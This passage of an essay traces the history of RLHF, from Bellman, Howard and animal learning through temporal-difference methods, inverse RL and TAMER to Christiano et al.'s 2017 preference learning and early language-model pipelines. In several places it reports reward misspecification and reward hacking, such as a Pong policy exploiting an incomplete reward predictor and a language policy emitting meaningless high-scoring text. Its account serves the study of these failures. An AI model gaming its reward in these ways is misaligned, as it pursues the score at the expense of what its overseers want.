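In 1960 Ronald Howard published policy iteration, a faster way to find the best policy. It starts with any policy, works out the value of each state under it, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. Rawat's example, a problem with 50 states and 50 actions in each, has about 10⁸⁵ possible policies, but Howard's method finds the best one in a handful of rounds. Howard applied it to a toymaker's production, taxi dispatch and car replacement.

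Bellman and Howard made the goal a separate input to the method of finding a controller. Someone who wanted taxis to save fuel instead of earning fares could change the rewards, r, and keep the same transition probabilities, P, and the same method. They would still have to recalculate the values and the policy, which depend on r, so each finished controller suited one particular goal.

Their methods also could not have produced a chat assistant, because the designer had to know the transition probabilities in advance and calculate a value for every state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls a rough estimate from the early 1990s that a single pass through them would take the fastest computers more than 1,000 years.

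### Learning from rewards

Animals can learn without a list of transition probabilities. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open from the inside, with food in view outside. Rawat reports that the first cat to escape from the simplest box took 160 seconds, after clawing at the walls and pushing at the bars. By its 24th trial it took 6 seconds. The cats improved gradually, with no sign of sudden insight. Thorndike concluded that when satisfaction follows a response, the connection between the situation and that response grows stronger, and when discomfort follows, it grows weaker. He called this the law of effect.

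B. F. Skinner later ran experiments in which a rat that pressed a lever could receive food at some times and an electric shock at others (Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger, *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance*, 2020). The experimenter could therefore change what the rat had to do without changing how it learned. Howard makes the same separation on paper. Lambert and colleagues trace the word "reward" in machine learning to this research on animals.

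In 1948, Alan Turing described a machine that would learn from pain and pleasure signals. When its table had no instruction for a situation, the machine would make a random, tentative entry and act on it. A pain signal would cancel all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. According to Sutton's *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning* (1992), the term "reinforcement learning" apparently comes from a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and two control theorists introduced it independently in 1965.

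Minsky's paper also named the credit assignment problem. A player who wins a game of checkers after 40 moves knows the game went well, but not which moves won it. Turing's machine would have made all 40 moves permanent, including any mistakes.

Few researchers worked on this problem in the following years. Barto thinks many who believed they were studying trial-and-error learning were actually studying error correction. Calculating an error requires the right answer, such as the correct label for a photograph. A reward evaluates what the learner did, and whoever gives it may not know what would have been better. Barto compares this to a film critic, who can dislike a film without being able to say how to improve it. The critic could even judge a film without seeing it, by its effect on other viewers.

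This distinction matters for RLHF because a labeller can prefer the warm answer to the blunt one without being able to write a better answer than either. A thermostat's error gives the size and direction of the correction, but a score of 1.3 for the warm answer doesn't show how to change the answer to improve it. The algorithm has to sample other answers from the policy and compare their scores.

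Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer, worked on both kinds of learning. In 1960 he and Marcian Hoff described an error-correcting method as trial and error. In 1973 he, Narendra Gupta and Sidhartha Maitra changed the method to learn blackjack from wins and losses alone. After a win, the program adjusted itself as though its decisions had been correct, and after a loss as though they had been wrong. They called this "learning with a critic", in contrast to learning with a teacher. Barto describes this work as an isolated foray.

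The revival came from a hypothesis by Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force, that each neuron is a hedonist that seeks its own form of pleasure and avoids its own form of pain. In the late 1970s Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's ideas were new and worth pursuing, and Sutton joined later as a graduate student. They concluded that artificial intelligence had largely neglected learning by trial and error, and they spent much of their careers studying it.

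### Predictions that learn from later predictions

One answer to the credit assignment problem drew on research into animals' expectations. In an experiment that Leon Kamin reported in 1969, rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. Kamin then added a light to the noise, still followed by the shock. When he later showed the rats the light alone, they were not afraid of it, because the noise had already predicted the shock and the light added no new information. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a rule that an animal changes its prediction in proportion to the difference between what happened and what it expected.

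Rescorla and Wagner's rule covers a single outcome that follows immediately. Sutton extended it to later outcomes by using the next prediction as a stand-in for the rewards still to come:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old value, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The expression in brackets is the difference between two successive predictions, plus any reward received between them. Sutton called the method temporal-difference learning.

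For example, suppose the learner has no information about the chain from A to C, starts with values of zero, and closes half of each difference (α = 0.5). It goes through the chain from A to the end several times and updates each state's value as it leaves that state.

| Pass | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
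| After many passes | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first pass, only C's value changes, because only C leads directly to the reward. On the second pass, B's value rises because C's has risen, and on the third, A's rises too. The values approach the ones Bellman's method gives, although the learner only moves forwards and is never given a list of probabilities.

In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used this idea to balance a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell, perhaps long after the push that caused the fall. They divided the learner into a critic, which predicted future penalties, and an actor, which chose the pushes. If a push made the critic's prediction worse, the actor could learn from that immediately instead of waiting for the pole to fall.

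The third step of RLHF commonly uses the same arrangement, with the policy as the actor and the value function as the critic. On the second view, this is strong evidence of direct descent, because developers adopted a decades-old credit-assignment method that had nothing to do with language or preferences.

### Reinforcement meets dynamic programming

Barto says he was surprised by how closely temporal-difference learning resembled dynamic programming, Bellman's family of methods. Dynamic programming had seemed irrelevant to learning because it works backwards from the end, whereas experience runs forwards. But repeated forward passes can have the same effect, as the table shows. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used a similar method in 1959, yet Barto found no sign that Samuel and Bellman ever cited each other.

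Werbos says he made the connection much earlier, in a 1968 paper where he argued that reinforcement learning could explain intelligence in the brain. The learner would maximise expected future utility, an aim he took from von Neumann and Morgenstern, by approximating dynamic programming as Howard had formulated it. Werbos says nobody had pointed out this possibility before.

The paper had little immediate effect. Werbos called the part that evaluates situations an "Emotional System", and writes that neither he nor anyone else followed up the procedures he proposed for training it. In 1972 his Harvard thesis proposal included a more developed design, but his committee wanted him to focus on backpropagation, a way of calculating how each part of a network affects its output. He published his methods between 1977 and 1981. Sutton noticed another paper in 1987, and Werbos says their discussions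 led Sutton and Barto to pursue the connection.

Werbos is the source for the claim that he was first, but Barto confirms part of his account. Barto credits Werbos's 1977 work with recognising the links between dynamic programming, prediction and learning, and says it began a separate line of research. Chris Watkins completed the connection in 1989 with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action in each state from experience. Two years later, Sutton and colleagues could present reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple and direct form of adaptive optimal control.

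Werbos adopted von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of what to maximise, but not their method of measuring it. Supporters of the first view could claim his paper because his learner maximises a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, but the learner receives that utility as a ready-made number.

The combined method proved general. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon in the early 1990s by playing more than a million games against itself. It reached nearly the level of the world's best players, though it visited only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Barto's student Robert Crites then used reinforcement learning to control four elevators in a simulated ten-storey building. After 60,000 hours of simulated operation, which took four days to run, his controllers performed better than the best existing rules he and Barto knew of, but nobody tried them in a real building.

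### The boundary around the agent

Researchers could move from backgammon to elevators because they described both problems in the same way. The agent learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. In backgammon, the state is the position of the pieces, and the reward comes at the end of the game. For elevators, the state includes the waiting passengers, and the reward depends on how long they wait.

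The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, which may differ from the physical edge of a machine. A robot's battery belongs to the environment if the agent cannot set its charge at will. The reward also belongs to the environment, because an agent that could set its own reward could give itself the maximum and do nothing else. For the policy in RLHF, the environment therefore includes the prompt and the reward model. Rawat notes that economists use "agent" for a human decision-maker, whereas in reinforcement learning any people involved are part of the environment that supplies the reward.

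Sutton drew a general conclusion from this arrangement, the reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. If this is right, a designer who can describe a goal should in principle be able to describe it as a reward.

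The hypothesis raises the question of whether a thermostat has a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 essay in which Sutton answers with an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand its behaviour in terms of one. Sutton thus makes having a goal depend partly on the observer, whereas Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had looked for purpose in the machine's feedback signals.

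David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further in *Reward is enough* (2021), where they proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence, including perception, language and social intelligence. The reward hypothesis is only about what a goal is, so someone could accept that every goal can take the form of a reward and still doubt that maximising one would produce language.

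Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the 2021 paper restates radical behaviourism, Skinner's programme of explaining behaviour by its history of reinforcement. States correspond to stimuli, actions to responses and rewards to reinforcement, so in his view the newer theory adds computing techniques but no new explanation. Silver et al. had anticipated the comparison and replied that a reinforcement learning agent can construct and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even the most radical behaviourists never denied that animals have internal states, but considered them secondary or irrelevant to explaining behaviour.

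Glukhov is right that internal states alone do not set a learner apart from stimulus-response theory, but how the learner uses them can. Charpentier and colleagues describe Edward Tolman's experiments with rats in mazes. When experimenters blocked a familiar path, a rat that had learned only a chain of responses should have been lost. Tolman proposed that rats form a map of the maze, which lets them find another way. A reinforcement learning agent with a model of its surroundings can do the same, and its behaviour is hard to explain without that model. This differs from stimulus-response theory, even though the agent still learns from rewards.

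TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) criticises the claim that reward is enough as so vague that it is almost meaningless, and as resting on repeated assertion rather than specific evidence. If some reward fits whatever an intelligent creature does, no behaviour can count against the claim. A similar problem arises in consumer theory, where a utility function can be found to fit any consistent set of purchases.

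Researchers also disagree about the more modest reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among the dogmas that have shaped the field. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for it to hold.

None of these objections rules out the second view, because RLHF requires only that developers can find a reward that leads a language model to give acceptable answers. It does not require every goal to be a reward, or every ability to come from a reward.

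### Where the reward comes from

The theory includes no method for finding that reward. In Rawat's comparison of the two fields, economists try to discover what people want to achieve, while control engineers usually take the objective as given and ask how to achieve it. Economists infer a utility from people's choices, whereas a reward is a function that somebody specifies in advance. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which costs would make a given controller optimal, but this reverse problem remained a minor topic.

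For many tasks, taking the reward as given is harmless. The rules of backgammon determine who has won, and anyone can see when a balancing pole has fallen. Lambert and colleagues quote Singh, Barto and Richard Lewis, who compare the rewards in reinforcement learning to the primary rewards that evolution hard-wired into animals because of their importance for reproduction. Developers of a chat assistant can't rely on rules or evolution to supply the reward.

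A reward that looks obvious can also be wrong. *Reward is enough* imagines a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and must therefore learn to recognise utensils, remember where they are and persuade children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. The designer would have to add constraints, and perhaps revise them whenever a child or pet joined the household. Glukhov accepts that the reward can include these constraints, but a person still has to think of them.

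Designers often learn what they want by watching a machine work. The owner of the water tank might start with ρ at 1, find the pump too noisy, and raise ρ until the noise is tolerable. The final value would reflect the owner's reactions to several controllers, even though it appears in the equation as a fixed part of the problem. Control theory provides a way to find the best gain for a given ρ, but the owner has to choose ρ.

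Supporters of the second view can therefore explain why RLHF did not follow soon after 1998. Researchers had a general method for pursuing a reward, and they tried it on tasks whose reward they could write down. Nobody could write a formula that scored the warm answer above the blunt one for the right reasons. Barto's film critic shows that people can evaluate something without a formula, or even without knowing a better alternative, so a person's judgement could in principle have served as the reward. But whoever set the problem in Bellman's chain chose the final reward of 10, and Bellman's method has no step for asking anyone whether that number is right.

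## Third view: people became the source of reward, 2000–2017

By 1998 there were good methods for scoring a fixed list of options and for maximising any given score, but somebody still had to write the formula that scored new behaviour. People who cannot write such a formula can still show a machine what they want, praise it as it works, or pick the better of two attempts. Between 2000 and 2017, researchers developed ways to turn these demonstrations, praise and comparisons into rewards. Advocates of the third view regard this as the missing part of RLHF.

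In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed the need for that formula. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people to compare short video clips, and they write that their approach "separates learning the goal from learning the behavior to achieve it". In *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017) called it a step towards safe AI, because a formula that gets a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour.

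Their experiments with Enduro, an Atari racing game, illustrate the separation. The usual aim is to overtake as many cars as possible, and a program learned to do so from people who preferred clips with more overtaking. The researchers then judged clips by whether the car stayed level with the others. The same algorithm with the same settings learned to drive that way without anyone writing a formula for it.

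Earlier researchers had also tried to get rewards from people, but their methods left the goal partly joined to the behaviour.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Control engineers posed the problem well before 2000. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, looked for the criterion behind a given optimal policy and solved some simple cases. A year later Kalman studied the problem for linear systems with a single control and quadratic costs like those of the water tank. He proved that a stable controller of this kind is optimal for some such cost exactly when its feedback does not magnify the effects of variations in its components at any frequency. Black had added feedback to his amplifiers to reduce those effects.

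The water tank shows how the calculation runs backwards. Its cost was x² + ρu², where x is the error in the water level and u is the amount of pumping. If an observer sees the pump correct a fraction g of the error every hour, the weight on pumping must be

ρ = (1 − g) / g²

A pump that corrects half the error each hour therefore has a ρ of 2. But the observer can work this out only because the formula gives the water level a weight of 1. If both weights are unknown, the observer can learn only their ratio from the pump's behaviour, so weights of 1 and 2 fit as well as 100 and 200. Weights of 0 and 0 also fit, since every controller is optimal when nothing is penalized.

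Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied inverse optimal control to people in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They noted that designers often chose costs by trial and error. They hoped to recover people's real criteria from the behaviour of human operators, who watched an error on a display and moved a control to reduce it. From published equations for how operators respond, they calculated which costs the operators would be minimising.

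They had too few equations to determine every weight, so they set the weight on using the control to 1 and left out combinations of variables. Some of the other weights still came out negative, as though the operators wanted certain errors to grow. Similarly, if the tank's pump overcorrects by 20%, the formula gives a ρ of −0.14, as though the owner valued pumping for its own sake. Obermayer and Muckler considered their data inconclusive because they often had only one operator for each condition. The operators might also have been minimising a cost of another form, or reacting to information that the equations left out. The two authors also doubted that a single number could express what people want from even a fairly simple system.

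Inverse reinforcement learning is the same problem of finding the reward from the behaviour, set in a Markov decision process. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to help machines learn skills from experts and to help scientists find out which reward a natural system maximises. They described all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, then gave three algorithms for finding one.

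In the earlier chain, A leads to B and B to C, with a reward at the end and an exit from A that gives an immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the final reward is worth 0.81 times its size when the agent is at A. Someone who sees the agent continue past the exit learns only that 0.81 times the final reward is at least as large as the exit reward. A final reward of 10 and an exit reward of 8 fit this, but so do 10 and 0, or 0 and 0.

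The difference between these alternatives matters when circumstances change. If the chain becomes two steps longer, a final reward of 10 is worth only 6.56 at A. An agent that gets 8 for leaving should now take the exit, while one that gets nothing for leaving should continue. Ng and Russell handled the ambiguity by favouring rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 10, the widest margin comes from 10 at the end and 0 at the exit. These values explain the original behaviour perfectly, but if the exit reward is really 8, an agent using them would wrongly continue along the longer chain.

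Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked around the ambiguity. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed and its number of collisions. A learner that matches the expert's average speed and number of collisions must then earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but they proved that its policy performs almost as well as the expert under that reward.

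That is enough for someone who only wants a car driven like the expert's, but it is less useful to someone who wants the goal as a separate part to use with another car or on other roads. Inverse reinforcement learning also requires somebody who can already do the task, preferably well. Martin, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that people solve the same problem in different ways and that even one person is not always consistent. For some tasks there is no expert. Many people would recognise a backflip by a one-legged robot, for example, but few could control its joints to produce one.

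### Rewards predicted from approval

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a framework meant to let people without programming skills train machines. A person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The signals arrive slightly late, so TAMER spreads the credit for each one over the agent's recent actions. It fits a model that predicts which signal the trainer would give for any action in any situation, and the agent chooses the action with the highest predicted signal.

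TAMER thus had a reward model, but its agent chose each action based only on the approval expected for that action, not on anything that might follow. In reinforcement learning terms, its discount factor was 0.

With the ordinary rewards, an agent this short-sighted would take the exit in the chain, because leaving gives it 8 at once and continuing gives it nothing yet. Under TAMER it can still continue, because the trainer knows about the reward at the end and approves of the step towards B. The approval therefore reflects both the trainer's goal and their plan for reaching it. If someone blocks the path between B and C, the trainer has to notice and start disapproving of a step that used to be right, whereas an agent with the underlying rewards could find a new plan by itself.

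Making the agent more far-sighted does not necessarily help. Suppose a trainer gives one point for every sensible-looking step and the goal is three steps away. At a discount factor of 0.9, going straight to the goal earns 2.71 points, while walking in circles can earn nearly 10 if the steps keep looking sensible. Such approval works as immediate advice but may be a poor reward for an algorithm that adds up future rewards.

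*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the TAMER framework to complex inputs such as images in the same year that Christiano and colleagues published their method. Supporters of the third view therefore don't need to claim that comparisons were the only kind of judgement that could be scaled up.

### Rewards from comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people only have to compare behaviours. Several groups worked on this approach in 2011 and 2012. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, says the approach has the same aim as inverse reinforcement learning, to find a hidden reward, but uses preferences as evidence instead of a demonstration.

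Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag came closest to the later design, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithm follows the same basic approach. Akrour's group had people compare whole attempts at a task, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features that a programmer had chosen. This worked in small problems, including some with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). But the programmer still had to write part of the goal by hand. To get a backflip, for example, they would have to guess which measurements distinguish a good one.

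Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked for comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, as the 2017 method later did. They assumed that the person has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever behaviour is closer to it. Their program used the answers to calculate the most probable ideal policy, then carried it out. That policy was both the goal and the behaviour, so reinforcement learning was not needed. They tested the method only on answers generated by their own model of a person.

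Johannes Fürnkranz and his colleagues instead used preferences in place of a reward. They published a formal framework for reinforcement learning from preferences and a preference-based version of policy iteration, which Howard had introduced for numerical rewards. Their work therefore didn't supply the third step of RLHF, which needs preferences to produce a reward.

### The 2017 algorithm

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. At first its policy moves it at random, and the program cuts recordings of these movements into 1.5-second clips. A person watches two clips and chooses the better one, declares a tie, or says they cannot tell. If they cannot tell, the program discards the pair.

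A neural network, the reward predictor, gives a number to each moment of a clip, and the sum of these numbers is the clip's predicted reward. If the two clips have totals of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with total rewards as the scores. Suppose each clip has only three moments (the real ones had between 15 and 60). The first clip gets rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, for a total of 1.6, and the second gets 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5. The gap is 1.1, so the predictor gives the first clip a 75% chance of being preferred.

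The program then adjusts the predictor to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the probabilities fit the answers:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P) ]

The sum covers all the recorded pairs. If the person chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, and if they chose the second, the values swap. For a tie, both are ½. In the example, the pair adds 0.29 to the loss if the person chooses the first clip, as the predictor expected, and 1.39 if they choose the second. The loss pushes the gap to change in proportion to the probability the predictor gave the rejected clip, so the surprising answer has three times the effect of the expected one.

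Minimising this loss makes the recorded answers as probable as possible, as in Zermelo's method for chess. Unlike that method, the 2017 predictor can score movements that nobody has compared, because it calculates rewards from what happens in a clip.

The person judges each clip as a whole, without marking the moment that decided it. If people keep preferring clips in which Hopper's body is high, the predictor can reduce its loss by assigning more reward to such moments wherever they occur. With enough comparisons, it can therefore learn which moments in a clip deserve credit. The reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which movements eventually lead to those moments.

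Christiano and colleagues added several refinements to this basic method:

- People sometimes press the wrong key, however obvious the choice. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%. A wrong answer to a pair with a gap of 5 then adds 2.9 to the loss instead of 5.0, so isolated slips do less damage.
- They trained an ensemble of three predictors, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.
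- The program drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and sent people the ones on which the three predictors disagreed most. This should have made each answer more informative, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.
- Since comparisons cannot determine where zero is, the researchers set the average reward to zero and fixed the spread.

Three processes run in parallel. In the first, the policy acts and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, people compare recorded clips of the policy's behaviour. In the third, the predictor learns from these comparisons, and the updated predictor is passed back to the first process.

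*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) presents the method as a repeating sequence of collecting behaviour, asking for preferences, fitting the reward and improving the policy. This is easier to follow than the original version, in which the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it.

### Results against the true reward

The researchers first chose tasks that already had a reward, eight in simulated robotics and seven Atari games. They hid this true reward from the learner and used it to measure success. They also removed indirect clues by covering the score on the Atari screen with a black rectangle and by not ending episodes when a robot fell over, since the learner could have inferred from the ending alone that falling was bad. They dropped the robots' penalty for large torques because nobody can see torque in a video.

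Contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm made most of the comparisons, about 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average, so a task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. As a baseline, the researchers also trained policies on comparisons from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

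On the robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained directly on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The Atari results varied more.

| Game | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 synthetic comparisons |
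| Seaquest | Nearly equal with synthetic comparisons, but slower |
| Qbert | Nearly equal but slower with synthetic comparisons; never passed the first level with human ones |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Substantial improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Better with human comparisons |

On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. One of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

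Low cost is an important part of the case for 2017 as the decisive year. Rewarding every step by hand would have been impractical for programs that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. They reported that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing for an Atari game cost about $25. They concluded that further savings in human time would bring diminishing returns.

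They then taught behaviours that had no existing reward. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Driving level with other cars in Enduro took about 1,300 comparisons, and the program still had trouble when the background changed. These experiments are closest to the method's purpose, but with no true reward to measure against, the evidence is videos of the results. The researchers also made these comparisons themselves, so the backflips do not show that someone outside the team could have taught them.

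### How separate the goal was

The algorithms support the claim that these parts had become separate. For the robots, the researchers used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change the policy. For the games, they used advantage actor-critic, which has the same two-part design as the program that balanced a pole. Both algorithms already existed and worked with the learned reward at nearly the same settings as with an ordinary reward. The researchers adjusted only a bonus that encourages the robots to try varied movements.

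We would expect this if any suitable algorithm can use the predictor as its reward. It isn't a controlled test, though, because the predictors also differed between the robots and the games. The researchers also limited their choice of algorithms to policy gradient methods, because these cope well with a reward that changes during training.

Enduro is better evidence because the game and the method stayed the same while the goal changed. The synthetic comparisons are also evidence, since a program could replace the contractors without changing the rest of the system. The method therefore does not depend on where the comparisons come from.

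The results for Pong count against the claim. In one experiment, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it. Some of the resulting policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The comparisons were synthetic, so human error cannot explain the failure. A beginner at Pong loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably gave the predictor much more information about losing than about scoring. The policy became very good at the part of the true reward that the predictor had learned.

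Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined with RL". A designer can write the water tank's cost function before anyone builds a controller, and it stays the same however well the controller works. But the Pong predictor needed human feedback on the policy's play as it improved, so the researchers could not finish specifying the goal before training the policy.

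Supporters of the third view can reply that the goal never changed. The judge wanted to win at Pong throughout, and new comparisons only corrected an incomplete record of that wish. This reply fairly defends the distinction between goals and behaviour. But the policy maximises reward according to that record, and the record's accuracy depends on the behaviour the policy has produced so far.

People may also have been judging more than the goal. In Enduro, contractors tended to reward progress towards passing a car, before the pass was complete. This helped, because a program that explores at random seldom overtakes anything. TAMER uses the same kind of foresight from its trainers. One reviewer of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) for the NIPS conference suspected that people's preferences reflect something closer to value than to reward. If so, the predictor learns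 partly what the person wants and partly what they expect to lead to it.

Foresight can't be the full explanation, because synthetic comparisons involved none. With 1,400 of them, the robots did slightly better on average than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor learned to reward behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards, which would make it partly a value function. Another reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The conference version of the paper adds that the scale of the rewards or the exploration bonus might explain the difference.

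The instructions to contractors complicate the idea that people were the source of the reward. For Ant, a four-legged robot, contractors had to prefer a robot that stood upright and break ties by choosing the one moving faster to the right. The researchers had in effect written a rough reward in English, and the contractors applied it to the clips. Their comparisons worked much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instruction to prefer an upright robot was useful. Even so, writing "upright" is much easier than working out a formula for it from the robot's joint positions.

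Two of the three reviewers regarded the paper as an incremental or even trivial extension of earlier work, and the researchers describe scale as their key contribution. If the reviewers are right, the idea of using comparisons to separate goals from behaviour existed by about 2012, and the paper only demonstrated it on a larger scale. But greater scale also changed what the designer had to supply. Akrour's group needed features that someone had chosen for the task, whereas the Atari predictor worked directly from screen images. A person could then teach a goal without knowing which measurements defined it, which separated goals from behaviour more strongly than earlier methods had.

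The method still depended on behaviour that people could usefully compare from the start of training. A contractor could compare even the results of a random policy, because one flailing robot will usually get a little further to the right than another. With two random strings of words, a labeller would have almost no basis for a choice.

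## Fourth view: language models turned the parts into a pipeline, 2019–2022

A pretrained language model removes this obstacle because it can write readable text before anyone has compared its answers. On the fourth view, this made RLHF practical outside research. By 2017 researchers knew how to fit scores to comparisons, how to maximise a score and how to get one from people, but they still trained each policy and each reward predictor from scratch for one robot or one game. From 2019 they could start every part of the pipeline from the same pretrained network.

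Pretraining greatly reduced how much people had to teach. Christiano and colleagues collected about 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, from which the predictor had to learn how to interpret the screen as well as what people liked. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, needed about 5,000 choices to make a language model continue stories more cheerfully. Continuing a passage from any book is a much broader task than playing Pong, but it took no more human judgements because the model had already learned grammar, and a good deal about cheerful writing, from pretraining.

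Larger models also helped. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the accuracy of Stiennon and colleagues' reward model by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that RLHF made their small models worse at many standard language tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly improved.

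Researchers had applied reinforcement learning to language before, usually with a formula as the reward. For summaries, the usual formula was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from a model trained by imitation, but no more often than chance on summaries from their RLHF model. A learned reward was an obvious alternative, but it required a model that could interpret the summaries.

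### One network, several copies

Ziegler and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. They turned one copy into the policy and another into the reward model. They kept a third copy fixed as the reference model so that they could measure how far the policy had moved from it.

Making a reward model takes only a small change. By the end of a text, this version of GPT-2 has converted the text into 1,280 numbers. Its last layer normally uses these to score each of the 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The researchers replaced that layer with one that multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the results. Only these weights start at random, but training adjusts the whole network.

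For a pair of answers, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the gap. This is the 2017 loss without the allowances for ties and slips. The signs are easy to get wrong. Ziegler and colleagues omit the minus from their version for choices among four answers, and Lambert and colleagues reverse the sign in theirs. A program that minimised either formula as printed would learn to prefer the answers people rejected.

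The 2017 predictor gave a reward to every moment of a clip, but these reward models score only the finished answer. Stiennon and colleagues set the discount factor to 1, so the first word of a summary gets as much credit as the last. Ouyang and colleagues treat each prompt as a separate problem that ends when the policy has answered. Their policy therefore gets no extra reward for a reply that would improve the later conversation, and training uses little of the long-range planning that Bellman's method makes possible.

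Separate copies use a lot of memory, so Ziegler and colleagues tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, but they could not get it to work. They had at most 60,000 human choices for training the reward model but two million attempts by the policy. Training the network on the choices enough to keep pace with the policy's training would have made it overfit them. Stiennon and colleagues also kept their value function separate from the policy, because updates to the value function could otherwise damage the policy early in training.

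By 2022 language models were also writing prompts for the reinforcement learning stage of the pipeline. Bai and colleagues used 137,000 prompts from their human data and had a language model write another 369,000 in the same style. Training worked about equally well on both kinds.

### The KL penalty

A policy that pursues a learned score without restraint can find text that scores well and means nothing. Ziegler and colleagues showed this with a program that rated how positive a text was. Their policy learned to produce strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

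R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The policy gives the answer a probability of π(y | x), the reference model gives it π_ref(y | x), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

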